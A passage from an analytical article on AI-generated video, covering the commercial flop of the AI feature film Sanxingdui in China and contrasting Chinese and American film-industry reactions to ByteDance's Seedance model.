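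People who sell or defend these tools reply that the tools also help talented people who have no money. Mashrabov told viewers at a New York screening of *Hell Grind*, "Budgets and opportunities are not equally distributed across the world." Asia Society expected both a flood of slop and new work from gifted storytellers outside the United States.

Both are likely, but the flood of AI videos makes the storytellers harder to find. Bleasdale argues that AI material will make it even harder for human art to reach an audience, and the same must be true for good AI films. A gifted beginner can now afford effects such as a spaceship, but has to compete for attention with everyone else who is posting videos made with the same tools.

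Low cost is one of the technology's main selling points, and it has brought the content inflation that Feng Ji predicted, so early users aren't really to blame for the slop. Video platforms share much of the responsibility because they decide which of these clips people see.

### What Chinese audiences would pay for

The AI feature *Sanxingdui* opened in China on 23 October. By the evening of 3 November, it had sold about 59,000 tickets for 1.7 million yuan, or roughly $255,000, and filled fewer than 1% of the available seats. The film had cost at least 10 million yuan, and cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales.

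The reviewer for New Weekly, in *看完首部AI院线电影* ("After watching the first AI film in cinemas", 2026), paid 45 yuan for a ticket and shared the auditorium with two other people. Many people online asked why they should buy a ticket when AI dramas were free to watch. Another viewer told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui, in *《三星堆：未来往事》留下AI院线电影的第一课* (2026), that they had never become absorbed in the film, so nothing could interrupt their absorption. In one scene, a king threatens the heroine with a dagger and she keeps breathing evenly.

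The failure of *Sanxingdui* doesn't show that people reject video just because it is made with AI. Kong reports that AI short dramas on Douyin had more than 200 billion plays in September. Plays far outnumber viewers, but a large audience clearly tolerates AI in free, short episodes. Zhejiang Xuanchuan thinks the film failed mainly because of its script and that AI shouldn't be blamed. One flop can't settle whether that is right, and a better film made with Seedance might have done better. Still, the flop is a reason not to treat millions of free views as proof that people would pay.

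### The Chinese and American film industries

Chinese film-makers were quicker to use Seedance publicly. Besides Jia, the veteran martial-arts director Yuen Woo-ping used it for part of the end credits of *Blades of the Guardians*. TechNode reported in February that Yuen hoped AI would support action design and scriptwriting, though he was speaking to Doubao, which belongs to Seedance's maker. Stage performances at the Spring Festival Gala also used Seedance, according to KrASIA.

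In the United States, entertainment industry groups attacked Seedance 2.0 almost immediately. Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, said ByteDance had launched a service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also objected, and in June it approved contract language that pushes producers to bargain over synthetic performers. The screenwriter Rhett Reese feared for his colleagues' careers.

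Some Americans were much more welcoming. Jon Erwin, who remade effects for *Young Washington* with Seedance, has said that without AI tools his series *House of David* might never have gone into production and couldn't have provided 600 jobs, according to DoNews. Doug Liman is using AI alongside real actors in a film about Bitcoin. Demi Moore, a Cannes jury member, said the industry would lose if it fought AI, which is acceptance more than enthusiasm. Liman and Moore weren't endorsing Seedance in particular.

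The difference between American and Chinese reactions has a lot to do with who stood to lose. American studios owned many of the characters in the viral clips, and American actors, unlike Chinese actors, have a powerful independent union. ByteDance, a Chinese company, could also offer Chinese directors access and publicity in February, when Americans had no official way to use the model. Chinese rights holders also complained when they saw their own property copied, as Stephen Chow's agent did.

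Chinese doubts about AI's artistic value became more public in June, at the Shanghai International Film Festival. The Hong Kong actor Tony Leung Chiu-wai, who led the jury, said AI "has no soul" because it works within limits and reference materials that humans provide. Wang Changtian, chairman of the film company Enlight Media, thought AI could contribute to basic entertainment but would be only one of many factors in a masterpiece, according to China Daily's *AI and the future of movies* (2026).

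Quji Xiaojiang, who runs the AI production centre at Bona Film Group, gave the bluntest assessment at the festival. She said the technology still couldn't meet the public's expectations of high-quality films, and that enjoying a short AI video on a phone didn't mean anyone could sit through two hours of it in a cinema. Bona released *Sanxingdui*, which she produced, four months later.
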